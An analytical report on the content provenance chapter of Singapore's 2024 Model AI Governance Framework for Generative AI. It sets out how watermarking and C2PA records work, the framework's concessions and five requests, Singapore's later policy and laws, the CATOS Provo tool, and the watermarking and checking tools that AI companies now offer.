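# Content provenance in Singapore's 2024 Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI

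## What the 2024 framework says about content provenance

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* is a set of voluntary suggestions for governments and companies dealing with generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the country's digital and media sectors, wrote it with the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that IMDA wholly owns. They released a draft on 16 January 2024, took comments until 15 March and published the final text on 30 May. It extends a 2019 framework, revised in 2020, for older AI systems that make predictions from past data. Its nine dimensions are accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, testing and assurance, security, content provenance, safety and alignment research, and AI for the public good.

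Content provenance is information about where content came from, how it was made and how it has changed since. The framework's chapter on it has two pages of text, but the press gave it more weight. The Nation's *S'pore launches new governance framework for generative AI* (2024), which covered Deputy Prime Minister Heng Swee Keat's launch of the framework, opened with provenance and mentioned the other eight areas only as a group.

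No one is legally required to follow the framework. On its website, the AI Verify Foundation calls the contents "practical suggestions" that apply as initial steps. The law firm Linklaters, in *Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI 2024*, describes the framework as part of a voluntary, soft-law regime. Yee and Kim, in *Singapore's Digital & AI Governance*, describe the preference for such frameworks over a single binding AI statute as a deliberate policy choice. The framework remains current. JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a tracker of AI rules, still lists it, now alongside a 2026 framework for AI agents.

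### How the two techniques work

The chapter focuses on digital watermarking and cryptographic provenance, which is a conventional choice. NIST, the US standards institute, covers both in its overview of synthetic content, and a study for the European Commission (2026) surveys them, alongside fingerprinting, as the state of the art.

A digital watermark is a signal inside the content. An encoder adds a pattern to a finished picture by changing many of its pixels by amounts too small for the eye to notice. A matching decoder can later check a copy for the pattern, and in some schemes it also recovers a short message, such as an identification number. The Innovator's *Generative Watermarking A Building Block To Digital Trust* explains that in systems like Google DeepMind's SynthID, the encoder and decoder are typically two halves of one trained machine-learning model. A decoder from another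 system isn't built to detect that pattern.

A watermark can survive changes to a picture because its signal is in the pixels. According to the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, a good watermark can withstand changes such as cropping, rotation, screenshots and re-recording. Guo, a researcher interviewed by The Innovator, is less confident, saying that re-recording a picture or passing it through a second generative model can gradually erode the watermark until detection becomes unreliable. Both may be right, since watermarking schemes differ and damage accumulates. Viewers can therefore learn a good deal from detecting a watermark but very little from failing to detect one, because the picture may have come from a camera, from a generator that adds no watermark, or from one whose watermark someone has worn away.

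Cryptographic provenance puts the information in a signed record attached to the file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group that Adobe, Microsoft and other companies drive, and users see its records under the name Content Credentials. The process runs as follows:

1. A camera or program writes statements about the file into a record: which device or software made it, when, and whether AI was involved.
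2. It computes a hash of the image, a short string of characters that comes out differently if even one pixel changes, and adds the hash to the record.
3. It signs the record with a private key. An attached certificate identifies the holder of that key.
4. If someone later opens the file in editing software that supports C2PA, the software keeps the first record and adds another, which lists the edits, refers back to the original, holds a hash of the new image and carries a new signature.

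To check the file, a viewer's software recomputes the hash and tests the signatures. A mismatched hash means somebody changed the image after the last signature, and a failed signature means somebody tampered with the record.

A C2PA record can be removed without breaking the cryptography. It normally travels as metadata, which is data stored in the file next to the image, so any program that copies only the image leaves the record behind. *C2PA introduces watermark tech to combat media misinformation* says that credentials may be hard to fake but are easy to remove. (Despite the title, a C2PA record is not a watermark in the sense used here.) A valid signature shows who signed the file and that nothing has changed since, but it doesn't show that the scene was real. If someone uses a signing camera to photograph an AI-generated image on a screen, the photo will still carry a valid signature.

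To see how the techniques interact, suppose a press photographer photographs a flooded street with a camera that signs its files. A picture editor crops the picture, uses an AI tool to paint in a rescue boat, and saves it with a second signature. The AI tool may or may not add a watermark. A reader then downloads the picture and posts it on a platform whose software strips metadata.

| Stage | What a viewer can learn without a watermark | What a watermark adds |
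|---|---|---|
| The camera signs the photo | Which camera signed it, the recorded time, and that nobody has altered it since | Nothing yet, because the AI tool has not touched the picture |
| The editor crops it, adds the boat and signs | Both signatures, the crop and the use of AI | A second sign of AI use, for anyone with the right decoder |
| The platform strips the metadata | Nothing about origin or edits | That one company's AI tool had a hand in the picture, if the mark has survived and the viewer can reach that company's decoder |

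After the last stage, an image that once had a full record looks the same as one that never had any, and the editor's honest disclosure about the boat is gone. The watermark only partly repairs this, and it can mislead, because a viewer who learns only that AI was used on the picture may conclude that the flood was invented. One remedy is a watermark whose message points to a copy of the record on a server. Fingerprinting, which the ITU describes as computing a code from the pixels and matching it against other copies, can serve the same purpose. Both need somebody to maintain the database and a viewer's software to query it. In this sense the techniques complement each other, as Google maintains of C2PA and SynthID in *How we're increasing transparency for gen AI content with the C2PA*.

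### What the chapter concedes

The chapter, on pages 23 to 25, begins with deepfakes, misinformation and the integrity of elections. It then describes watermarks, with SynthID and Meta's Stable Signature as examples, and signed records, with C2PA as the example. In the chapter's most specific technical remark, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation write that only the company that encodes a watermark can decode it, because interoperable standards are lacking.

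This was a fair description at the time. Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, made the same point that January: a developer can build detectors only for its own watermark, so identifying them all would take coordination. Someone with an image of unknown origin would therefore have to ask one company after another. Strictly, though, detection depends on who holds the decoder, and a company could publish its decoder or run it for others. A public decoder would also let an attacker keep altering an image until the decoder no longer detects the watermark, so a common standard would not by itself solve the problem. Finding out whether companies have since opened their watermarks to one another would require looking at what they have built.

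The "Design" part of the chapter opens by conceding that it may not be feasible in the near term for every tool that creates, edits or displays content to support the techniques. A single unsupported program is enough to break the history in a signed record. According to the ITU's *Detecting deepfakes and generative AI*, Content Credentials aim at a global ecosystem of provenance applications and will have to be on all devices and platforms to work. IMDA and the Foundation also accept that provenance information can disappear, and a footnote names online tools and uploads to some platforms as causes. They call consumer understanding low, without giving a figure. They also expect malicious actors to get around the tools or, worse, to use them "to create a false sense of authenticity".

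That last problem differs from the others because a genuine credential on a fake picture misinforms viewers and makes them more confident, whereas a missing tool or a stripped record only leaves them uninformed. The framework deserves credit for including this problem even though it is meant to encourage trust. But it does not cover how common any of these failures was in 2024.

### The five steps

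From these limits the chapter derives what it wants done. It does so in running prose, without numbering, but the requests come to five:

1. Publishers support the embedding and display of watermarks and provenance details. The chapter uses "publishers" broadly, to take in social media platforms, browsers and media outlets.
2. Whoever implements the techniques does so properly and securely, so that bad actors cannot exploit them.
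3. The types of edit that call for a label become standard, so that a wholly AI-generated image and one with a small AI-generated patch do not look alike to the viewer.
4. The public comes to understand provenance and learns to use verification tools, with creators, publishers and solution providers helping policymakers to raise awareness.
5. The provenance details on display are as simple as possible.

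These are the chapter's only requests, so they are the only standard it offers for judging later developments. Some are stronger than others. IMDA and the Foundation see a "need" for publishers' support, secure implementation and public understanding, but say only that standard types of edit "would be helpful". They also say simplification should go as far as possible.

The list does not specifically ask companies that build image generators to watermark what their models produce, even though the chapter has just described two such companies' watermarks. The chapter also does not ask anyone to create interoperable watermark standards, even though it says outsiders cannot read a mark because such standards are lacking. The only standardisation it requests is for types of edit.

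It also does not specify which organisation must act, by when, or how to measure success. A platform that shows a credential on one image in a thousand could claim to be supporting display. The EU's AI Act is more demanding, at least on paper. According to the study for the European Commission, it requires machine-readable marks on AI output, and technical solutions that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Even criteria like these are hard to apply without an agreed test. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) notes that no standard protocol exists for measuring how robust a watermark is, and argues that a firm can therefore install a weak one and still claim to be in line with policy. The argument applies more strongly to Singapore's text, which does not mention robustness as a goal.

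IMDA and the Foundation go beyond voluntary action in one sentence, where they write that technical solutions alone may not be enough and "will likely have to be complemented by enforcement mechanisms". Morgan Lewis' *Singapore Expands Its AI Governance Approach to Include Generative AI* (2024), a law firm's summary, includes the remark even in its very short account of the dimension. But IMDA and the Foundation do not say what would be enforced, against whom, or under what law, and none of the five steps involves enforcement. A footnote cites two possible models, China's rules requiring watermarks on AI-generated content and the EU's transparency obligations for deepfakes, but only as evidence that governments recognise the problem.

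The framework can fairly be described as conditionally endorsing watermarking and provenance details in general, but not C2PA in particular. Lawyers have read it with different degrees of firmness. Linklaters tells organisations that they "should" support the embedding and display of watermarks and provenance details, while Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* uses the weaker "explore". The wording supports something in between. Where the framework first mentions the techniques, it only reports that governments "are looking to" them and that C2PA "is driving development" of an open standard. IMDA and the Foundation do not tell anyone to adopt C2PA, SynthID or any other named system. Yet it would make little sense to ask publishers to embed and display watermarks and provenance details if the drafters were neutral about them.

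### The draft and the consultation

The consultation changed little in this chapter. AGORA's *Proposed Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), an archived copy of the January draft, has almost the same running text as the final version, including every concession and all five steps. The only substantive addition in the final version is the sentence about enforcement. AGORA's copy leaves out footnotes and boxed text, so that sentence could have been in a box in the draft, but IMDA and the Foundation probably added it after hearing from respondents.

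According to IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework (Generative AI)* (2024), a factsheet issued with the final text, IMDA received more than 70 responses, and respondents endorsed the framework as comprehensive and robust. It is unclear which respondents did so. The framework's acknowledgements include Adobe, Google, the Future of Privacy Forum and the Motion Picture Association, but their responses do not appear to be public. The published submissions that cover provenance in the most detail come from two trade associations, neither of which asked for enforcement.

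BSA (2024), which represents business software companies, backed the C2PA standard by name, along with the Content Authenticity Initiative, the Adobe-led group that promotes it. It also asked IMDA to leave room for techniques to develop. BSA is an interested party, because its members include Adobe and Microsoft, which the framework identifies as driving C2PA. BSA said the initiative's approach, in conjunction with watermarking, provides "secure, indelible provenance", although the draft had already warned that provenance information can be stripped. BSA's claim is defensible only if a watermark reliably leads back to the stripped record.

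The other is CCIA (2024), an association of communications and technology firms, which agreed that consumers should be able to identify AI-generated content but wanted labels only on audio, photos and video that could deceive people, and any requirement limited to what is technically feasible. It argued that text should be exempt because text watermarks are trivial to remove, and because many people use AI output as a first draft, so a surviving mark could make a largely human text look machine-made. The second reason is a good objection, and is similar to the concern in the chapter about images with a small AI-generated portion.

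The final framework partly matches this request. According to a footnote, labelling refers mainly to images, video and audio, although technologies for labelling text are maturing. AGORA's copy of the draft lacks footnotes, so it is unclear from that copy whether CCIA's letter prompted the wording. CCIA had also asked IMDA and the Foundation to delete a passage on copyright owners' consent, but they expanded it instead to mention payment and licensing.

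Other respondents said little about provenance. The accountants' body ACCA, in *Proposed Model Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), noted only that it is linked to data quality. The letter in The App Association's *Comments of ACT* (2024), written for small software developers, does not mention it. In the final text, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation promised to keep working with such groups on implementation guidelines and resources, based on the framework's nine dimensions. Those guidelines would have been the natural place to say who should do what about provenance, and by when.

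## What Singapore's government did after 2024

As of September 2026, Singapore did not require anyone to use watermarks or provenance records. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), IMDA's parent ministry, explained its position in written answers to members of parliament that year. In February it called the technology unfinished, and by August it was prepared to consider a mandate.

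### The answers in parliament

Cai Yinzhou, a member of parliament, asked whether IMDA would mandate content filters and watermarking for high-risk AI tools, after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot Grok. He also asked how the ministry would audit AI models for compliance with the Model AI Governance Framework. In its answer of 25 February, MDDI (2026) said that testing standards and technical solutions were "still developing" and that it would update its policies as they matured. It cited the framework as an example of the practical support it already gives developers, but did not describe any audit.

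Rachel Ong then asked whether the government was studying watermarking or provenance standards, and whether the authorities could make platforms preserve and disclose metadata that identifies the original uploader. On 7 July, MDDI (2026) replied that it tracks these standards, engages with industry bodies such as C2PA, and will assess whether the techniques suit Singapore. It added that the police can require platforms to hand over uploaders' data when an offence comes to light. That power helps investigators identify who posted a file, but it does not require platforms to keep the record of how the file was made, which is what the framework addresses.

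The ministry made its strongest statement on 5 August, when Alex Yeo asked about a labelling rule like the EU's. MDDI (2026) said it would track how mature watermarking and provenance standards are "and assess if they should be mandated". The ministry had avoided that word in February, when Cai also asked about a mandate, so using it in August was probably a small step and not just an echo of Yeo's question. But MDDI gave no date and did not say what would count as mature, so outsiders cannot tell how close a decision is.

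In a later answer, on 8 September, MDDI (2026) called IMDA's new transparency guidelines for chatbots a voluntary baseline. Cassandra Lee had asked whether the government would make them compulsory in sensitive areas such as healthcare. MDDI said that any further measures would depend on how companies deploy the technology, what harms may arise and how well existing measures work. It did not mention watermarking.

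The chatbot guidelines do not set out who should do what about provenance. Their main feature, according to Xinhua's *Singapore encourages AI chatbot providers to display plain-language "info cards"* (2026), is a card that sets out a chatbot's capabilities and limits, safety practices, use of data and channels for reporting concerns. Because the card describes the chatbot and not its output, a reader may still be unable to tell whether a given picture came from that chatbot. Google and Meta, whose watermarks the 2024 framework cites as examples, are among the companies that intend to use the guidelines as a reference.

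### What the law does instead

Singapore has several laws that apply to synthetic content, and they mostly allow the authorities to act against particular harmful items. The most specific is the election law of October 2024, which The Star's *Singapore enforces law to tackle fake online election ads* (2025) reports came into force the following January. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, explained its four conditions in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading* (2024). The law bans an item during an election period if:

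1. it is, or includes, online election advertising;
2. somebody generated or manipulated it digitally, whether with AI or with older methods such as Photoshop and splicing;
3. it shows a candidate saying or doing something that the candidate did not say or do;
4. it is realistic enough for some members of the public to reasonably believe it.

The returning officer, who runs the election, can order people and platforms to take down such items. A social media service that disobeys faces a fine of up to S$1 million.

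The law does not require a label, and adding one is no defence. Asked about this by a member, Teo replied in *Closing Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading* (2024) that some people may not notice a label and that others can remove it before recirculating the content. The framework makes a similar concession about lost provenance information, but Teo used the point to argue for a ban. Provenance records also have no stated role in enforcement. Officials use detection tools to judge whether an item is manipulated, and rely mainly on the candidate's declaration to establish whether the depicted event took place. One tool compares a suspect video with a recording of the speaker's real voice.

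Teo later said that Singapore had largely avoided a spike in malicious deepfakes at the 2025 election, Marketing-Interactive reported. The law may have deterred some people, but a nine-day campaign with few deepfakes is weak evidence of whether it did.

The two Codes of Practice for Online Safety, one for designated social media services and one for app stores, apply all year round. MDDI said in its August answer that they require systems and processes to reduce users' exposure to harmful content, including content made with AI. IMDA's *Online Safety Assessment Report (OSAR) 2025* names six social media services under the first code, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. IMDA lists six kinds of content that this code covers: sexual content, violence, suicide and self-harm, cyberbullying, dangers to public health, and vice and organised crime. These categories depend on what an item depicts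 or encourages, not on how it was made, so a realistic but harmless AI-generated picture falls outside all six categories, whether or not it is labelled.

The Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act of 2025 set up a commission to help victims of online harm, which opened on 29 June 2026. The Act covers 13 categories of harm, according to Mothership's *S'pore's online harms agency to start on Jun. 29* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *Singapore new Online Safety Commission launches on 29 June 2026* (2026) lists the five that the commission took on first: harassment, intimate image abuse, image-based child abuse, doxxing and stalking. The commissioner can have harmful content taken down or restrict the perpetrator online, Lee (2026) reported in *Singapore's online harms agency to start on June 29*. These remedies address harm to individuals and do not require anyone to label content.

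Only one of these laws, the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA), produces something like a label. It lets a minister order someone to publish a correction notice about a false statement. Readers learn from the notice that a claim is wrong, but not where the content came from, and the notice appears only after an official has noticed the falsehood. On 2 March, MDDI (2026) listed the government's safeguards against deepfake campaigns. The list included the POFMA power, powers to block content under broadcasting and foreign-interference law, and the election ban, but not watermarks or provenance records.

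A common criticism of this approach is that it comes too late. A student case study published by the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026) argues that Singapore's tools are often strongest after harm has surfaced. In one of its examples, bots made intimate images of Singapore Sports School students without their consent, and the images spread through an online group. Copies kept resurfacing after the police stepped in.

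The criticism is fair, but labels would not necessarily have helped these victims, because an intimate fake humiliates the person in it even if every viewer knows it is fake. Labels are more useful against scams and political fakes, which work only if people believe them.

### The labelling code that has not appeared

The government once planned a binding duty to label. In September, MDDI announced in *New Legal Measures to Uphold Integrity of Online Advertising During Elections* (2024) that IMDA would introduce a code of practice on digitally manipulated content for certain social media services. In her opening speech in October, Teo said the code would come under POFMA and apply at all times, not only during elections. It would require platforms to be more open about generated or manipulated content, "such as through labelling". She said the government intended to issue the code in 2025,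 and in her closing speech she described the companies as receptive.

The code seems to have missed that date. As of March 2026, the POFMA Office's *Codes of Practice* listed only three codes, on credible sources of information, political advertisements and the abuse of online accounts, all of which already existed when Teo spoke. When Yeo asked in August about labelling and how it relates to the existing codes, MDDI did not mention the promised code. The Singapore Police Force's *Code of Practice for Social Media Services* (2026) took effect on 31 July 2026, but it falls under the law on online crime and targets malicious accounts and activities. The government does not appear to have issued the manipulated-content code or announced that it has dropped it.

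The code would have covered much of the framework's first step, having platforms display provenance details, and would have provided the enforcement that IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation said would probably be needed.

### The EU, China and the case for waiting

The EU and China have both assigned duties to particular parties. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark their output in a way that machines can read and detect, and requires those who use the systems to disclose when content is artificial or manipulated, according to the law firm RPC's *UK government publishes research briefing into labelling of GenAI content*. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, although the European Commission had proposed a delay until 2027. An accompanying draft code combines metadata, watermarks and visible labels, according to Creatives Unite's *Roadmap to August*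 (2026). China's rules, which have applied since September 2025, require platforms to look for watermarks and, where there is none, to prompt uploaders to declare AI-generated material, ThePrint reports. They also ban tampering with labels.

The EU, China and Singapore would treat the picture of the flooded street with an added rescue boat differently. In the EU, the company behind the AI tool would have to mark the picture, and the publisher might have to disclose that the boat was added. In China, the platform would have to check for a mark and question the uploader if it found none. In Singapore, the company, publisher and platform would have none of these duties, and the authorities could act only if the picture broke some other law, for instance as a falsehood against the public interest.

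Other countries have held back too. RPC notes that the UK has no legal duty to label AI content either, and BowerGroupAsia's *AI-Generated Content Labeling* reports that Australia decided in December 2025 not to pursue the mandatory AI guardrails it had proposed a year earlier.

MDDI says it is waiting because the standards are immature. Denise Wong, an assistant chief executive of IMDA, gave a more general reason in February 2026. She told a panel that Singapore legislates against clear harms, such as election deepfakes and scams, and leaves the rest to sectoral rules and to codes that it can update quickly. *How Trust and Safety Drive Innovation and Sustainable Growth* (Digital Watch, 2026) records the discussion.

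The argument that the techniques are immature has some merit, since a watermarking law would need an agreed test of robustness. But it is weaker for some of the framework's other measures. A platform that receives a file with a signed record, for example, could keep the record and show it to users without waiting for better watermarks. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the government's timetable, since in October 2024 Teo expected a code with a labelling duty to be ready in 2025. The government has not said whether it came to think the techniques were less ready than it had supposed or whether something else delayed the code.

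### CATOS and Provo

The government has been more active in building tools. It launched the Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety (CATOS), a research centre at the state agency A*STAR, on 15 May 2024, two weeks before IMDA published the final framework. MDDI's *Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety (CATOS) to Receive S$50 Million* (2024) gives the funding as S$20 million announced that January plus a further S$30 million, spread over five years. The extra money was mainly for detecting harmful content, further research and a sandbox where developers can test their tools. The ministry did not say how much of the total would go to provenance.

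The provenance work began at the launch of CATOS, which signed an agreement with Adobe to explore how Singapore could implement the technology. CATOS planned to offer plug-ins and other software to end users, Thian reported in *Singapore launches Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety (CATOS)*. The main result so far is Provo, a web application that attaches C2PA records to images and videos. CATOS says in the Provo user guide that technical difficulties and awkward processes have held back adoption, and that Provo is meant to remove them.

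To sign a file with Provo, the user logs in with a name and password received by e-mail, chooses a file and clicks a button to upload and sign it. Provo then produces a snippet of HTML, the code that web pages are written in, which the user pastes into a site built with a service such as Wix or WordPress. Provo accepts JPEG, PNG and SVG images and MP4 videos. The guide lists no audio formats, although two of the foreign cases that Teo described to parliament in 2024 involved faked voices.

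Visitors may see a small "Cr" logo, the mark for Content Credentials, on the signed image. They can also read the label with a free browser extension, according to Marketing-Interactive's *SG develops new tool to verify digital content and tackle deepfakes*, which relays a Straits Times report. The label is supposed to give the original publisher, the posting date and any edits made before publication. The guide's signing steps do not include listing edits, so that information would presumably have to come from an earlier record made by a camera or an editing program. Without such a record, a Provo signature would show who published the picture but little about how it was made.

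An extension also reaches only those who install it. The framework had called for browsers to support the display of provenance, so that viewers would not need to install anything. Public education could help, and the government runs programmes on deepfakes. The National Library Board's S.U.R.E. programme teaches people to check sources, and the Ministry of Home Affairs ran a campaign before the 2025 election about deepfakes in foreign influence operations. But ministers describe these programmes as lessons in vigilance, without mentioning Content Credentials or how to read them. As described, the programmes cover only part of the framework's fourth step, which includes learning to use verification tools.

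Provo follows the C2PA standard, so its records will be lost when content is reposted on a platform that strips metadata. The HTML snippet displays the signed image on the publisher's site, but it does not help a reader who sees a screenshot of it on social media. Marketing-Interactive reports that Provo's traceability "remains intact even when content is reposted or shared across platforms", but nothing in the guide supports this. The claim could be true if Provo also used a watermark or a fingerprint to recover the record, but the guide mentions neither.

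According to the article, the markers also disappear automatically if an unauthorised person manipulates the image. Under C2PA, a checking program should instead report that the hash no longer matches. A marker that disappeared would be less useful, because the altered image would look like one that nobody had signed.

CATOS had planned to release Provo for free in 2026, with details to follow in May. On 12 May it held a Content Authenticity Summit for nearly 200 people from government, media and technology companies. Content Authenticity Initiative's *Reflecting on the Singapore Content Authenticity Summit 2026* (2026) describes a demonstration of Provo as a newsroom tool, alongside a case study from the broadcaster Mediacorp, but reports no public launch. In August the guide still told users to look in their e-mail for a password, and the login page was on a commercial cloud host's domain.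 This looks more like a pilot for selected users than a general release. CATOS may have opened Provo to the public since, but it does not appear to have announced this.

Verifying users' identities may be one obstacle to opening Provo to everyone. CATOS told The Straits Times that it was working on a secure way to do this, possibly through Singpass, Singapore's national digital identity system. If an impostor could sign a fake in a newspaper's name, Provo would create the false sense of authenticity that the framework warns about.

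At the summit, Jasmin Lau, a minister of state at MDDI, stressed the importance of provenance technology but said that Singapore was being conservative about legislation because of the complexities involved. The panel, which included an IMDA official and representatives of Google and TikTok, discussed the uneven pace of C2PA adoption. The Content Authenticity Initiative's report of uneven adoption is more credible because the group has an interest in giving a positive account.

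### The HTX agreement and the count of members

Six days after the summit, a second state body signed an agreement with Adobe. The two-year partnership with HTX, the science and technology agency for Singapore's police and other home-affairs services, includes a proof of concept for C2PA records. HTX (2026) says it will also explore combining these records with its own watermarking techniques, which are designed to reveal manipulation. Outsiders could read such a watermark only if HTX gave them its decoder. This restriction may matter little if HTX only wants to protect the police's own images and documents, rather than let the public check them.

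Both agreements are with Adobe, which sells software that writes Content Credentials and helps lead work on the standard behind them. Adobe's involvement is a reason to look closely at figures about C2PA's success, though it does not make C2PA a bad choice. In its July answer, MDDI said that C2PA had "over 6,000 members". Seven weeks earlier, in HTX's announcement, an Adobe executive cited "over 3,700 members" in a sentence about the Content Authenticity Initiative and support for Content Credentials. The initiative is separate from C2PA, and MDDI may have given the initiative's membership as C2PA's. But that would not explain why the numbers differ, and neither statement defines a member.

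Even a correct count would show only how many organisations have signed up. The government's records are good evidence of what it intends, what it spends and which pilots it has begun, but they do not include how many files Provo has signed, how many people have installed the extension, or how often people in Singapore have opened and read a label.

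## What companies put in place, and why

By December 2026, Google, OpenAI, Meta, TikTok and Anthropic were all marking at least some of what their AI tools produced, and each ran a tool for checking its marks. Google and Meta developed the two watermarks that the 2024 framework gives as examples. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation thanked Google, Meta and OpenAI for feedback on the framework.

### Images, video and audio

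Google adds its SynthID watermark to images, video and audio from its own models. By May 2026 it had marked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio, according to *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026). Anyone can upload a file to the Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI made it, and the image and video checks are available in every country where the app is. Google has since added similar checks to Search and Chrome.

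The framework calls for browsers, among others, to support the display of provenance, and a check inside Chrome is a step towards that. But the reader has to select an image and ask about it, so someone who doesn't suspect a convincing fake learns nothing from the watermark.

People had used the Gemini check 50 million times by May, or about once for every 2,000 images and videos that Google had marked. Many of those checks were presumably on unmarked files. Totals like these are good evidence that some people use a feature, but they don't measure how often the check was right, how much of the AI-generated material in people's feeds carries a mark, or how many users were in Singapore.

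Google has published accuracy results for SynthID-O, a variant of its image watermark for outside partners, which its researchers tested in October 2025. Under the worst-case alterations, the detector found 99.72% of the marks while wrongly flagging 0.1% of unmarked images, and the next best method found 83.37%. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, points out that these results are Google's own and don't describe the detector the public now uses.

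Google also signs photographs. According to Tarre, the Pixel 10 was the first phone to attach Content Credentials to pictures from its built-in camera app, and in May Google said it would extend this to video on three generations of Pixel. Unlike the watermark, which flags AI output, these credentials help honest photographers show where their pictures came from.

OpenAI uses both techniques on images. It began attaching Content Credentials in 2024 and added SynthID in May 2026, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). It extended SynthID to audio in July. PDFs exported from its tools carry only a C2PA record, and OpenAI marks no video because it has discontinued its video generator, Sora.

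Meta now uses a watermark called Content Seal on material from its AI tools, including its new image generator, Muse Image. A European Broadcasting Union survey of detection tools describes the watermark (EBU, 2026). After Reuters found that Meta's checker missed some cropped images, Meta said the watermark should survive common edits but heavy cropping may destroy it. As of May, Meta also planned to use Content Credentials to label camera-captured photos and videos on Instagram. This would be closer than a separate checking page to what the framework asked of publishers, because people would see the label with the photo or video.

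TikTok's owner, ByteDance, combines C2PA records with invisible watermarks in TikTok, the video editor CapCut and several other apps. TikTok told users that this content is usually already labelled on its platforms, and that its checker is for copies shared elsewhere. In July 2026, TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee and announced an in-app hub for teaching AI literacy, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). The hub relates to the framework's fourth step, public understanding. A later tool, described in CNA's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026), lets politicians and large accounts find and report AI-generated content that uses their likeness, but it does not tell ordinary viewers where a video came from.

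The framework names Adobe and Microsoft as companies behind C2PA. Adobe's main addition since then is Content Authenticity, a free app that lets creators attach their verified identity to their work. It reached public beta in April 2025, according to CMOtech Asia's *The Ultimate Guide to Digital Provenance* (2026). Microsoft also resells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. OpenAI warns that watermark coverage varies there and refers customers to Microsoft for details, so the same model may produce marked or unmarked output depending on who sells access to it.

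### Text

The framework was concerned mainly with images, video and audio, but large developers now watermark text too. Google had put a text watermark on some of Gemini's answers by 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI introduced theirs in 2026. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the method:

1. At many points in a sentence, several next words would do equally well. After "the weather today was cold and", for example, a model could choose "grey" or "overcast".
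2. A model normally settles such choices with a random number. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words settle them instead.
3. Someone who holds the key can later test whether the words of a text match those choices more often than chance would explain.

The text watermark depends on choices between possible words, so it is weak in short passages, computer code and strictly factual statements, where there are few such choices. Light editing probably won't remove it, but a complete rewrite will.

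Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would carry this watermark. By December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models that carry it, some much older than the announcement, and Anthropic was applying the mark worldwide. For six older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. Claude also attaches C2PA records to images and other supported file types.

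In 2024 the trade association CCIA objected to text marks because a mark that survives in a largely human text could make it look machine-made. Anthropic's account addresses this objection only in part. If Claude corrects someone's grammar, nearly all the words remain the writer's, and there may be too little of a watermark to detect. But if Claude translates someone's essay, it chooses every word, so the translation carries the mark even though the ideas are all the writer's. Anthropic accepts that the watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited.

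OpenAI followed in October with its own text watermark, textGrain, but only for ChatGPT users in the EU. Business customers elsewhere can switch it on for text they generate through OpenAI's programming interface. In results OpenAI published for the EU's 24 official languages, the detector caught between 42.2% of marked texts (in Romanian) and 69.0% (in Spanish) when set to flag 1% of unmarked texts by mistake. OpenAI can strengthen the watermark where detection is poor. The test did not include Malay, Mandarin or Tamil, which are official languages in Singapore along with English.

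### Reading another company's watermark

The framework said in 2024 that only the company that encodes a watermark can decode it. This is no longer true for images, video and audio. On 7 October 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced a public site that checks for marks from Google and its partners. Those partners are OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* says Apple will join them soon. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) notes that Google had restricted the site to selected testers for over a year.

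| Checking tool | Whose marks it reads | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID Detector | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao | Anyone who signs in, within daily limits |
| OpenAI's checker for images, audio and PDFs | OpenAI | Anyone |
| Meta's checker | Meta | Anyone |
| TikTok's checker (preview) | ByteDance apps | Anyone |
| Anthropic's file checker | C2PA records issued by Claude | Anyone |
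| Anthropic's text detector | Claude | Approved organisations |
| OpenAI's text detector | OpenAI | Approved research and similar institutions |

This happened because other companies adopted Google's watermark. The industry did not agree on an open standard, and Meta's and ByteDance's marks remain outside the arrangement. The arrangement also works in only one direction, since OpenAI's checker looks only for OpenAI's marks. Companies that use SynthID are not guaranteed a listing on Google's site. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, counts the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs as a partner, but it was not among the four companies the site listed at launch.

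Someone who finds the picture of the flooded street with the added rescue boat on a platform that strips metadata now has less searching to do. If the editor added the boat with OpenAI's image tool, Google's site may now detect the mark. If the editor used Meta's tool, the reader must also think to try Meta's checker. Google's site indicates which segments of a video or audio file carry the mark, but for a still image it reports only whether a mark is present. The reader therefore still could not tell a small AI-generated patch, such as the boat, from a wholly generated picture, which is the distinction behind the framework's third step.

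Google warns users on its site that the tool is not a general AI detector and that a negative result does not rule out AI. The site's terms ban automated bulk checking, so a platform could not use it to screen uploads. In May, Google launched a separate paid cloud service for organisations with a group of trusted partners.

The framework's 2024 description still holds for text. Anthropic's method is a version of one that Google DeepMind published, but Anthropic uses its own key, so nobody can detect Claude's watermark with Google's key. OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open-source software, which would let other developers build on the method without access to OpenAI's key. Anthropic lets regulators, media organisations, fact-checkers and EU civil society groups apply to use its detector. A newsroom in Singapore might therefore qualify, but a Singaporean civil society group appears not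 to.

Any software that supports the C2PA standard can read C2PA records. The Gemini app, for instance, now checks for Content Credentials as well as SynthID.

### Companies in Singapore

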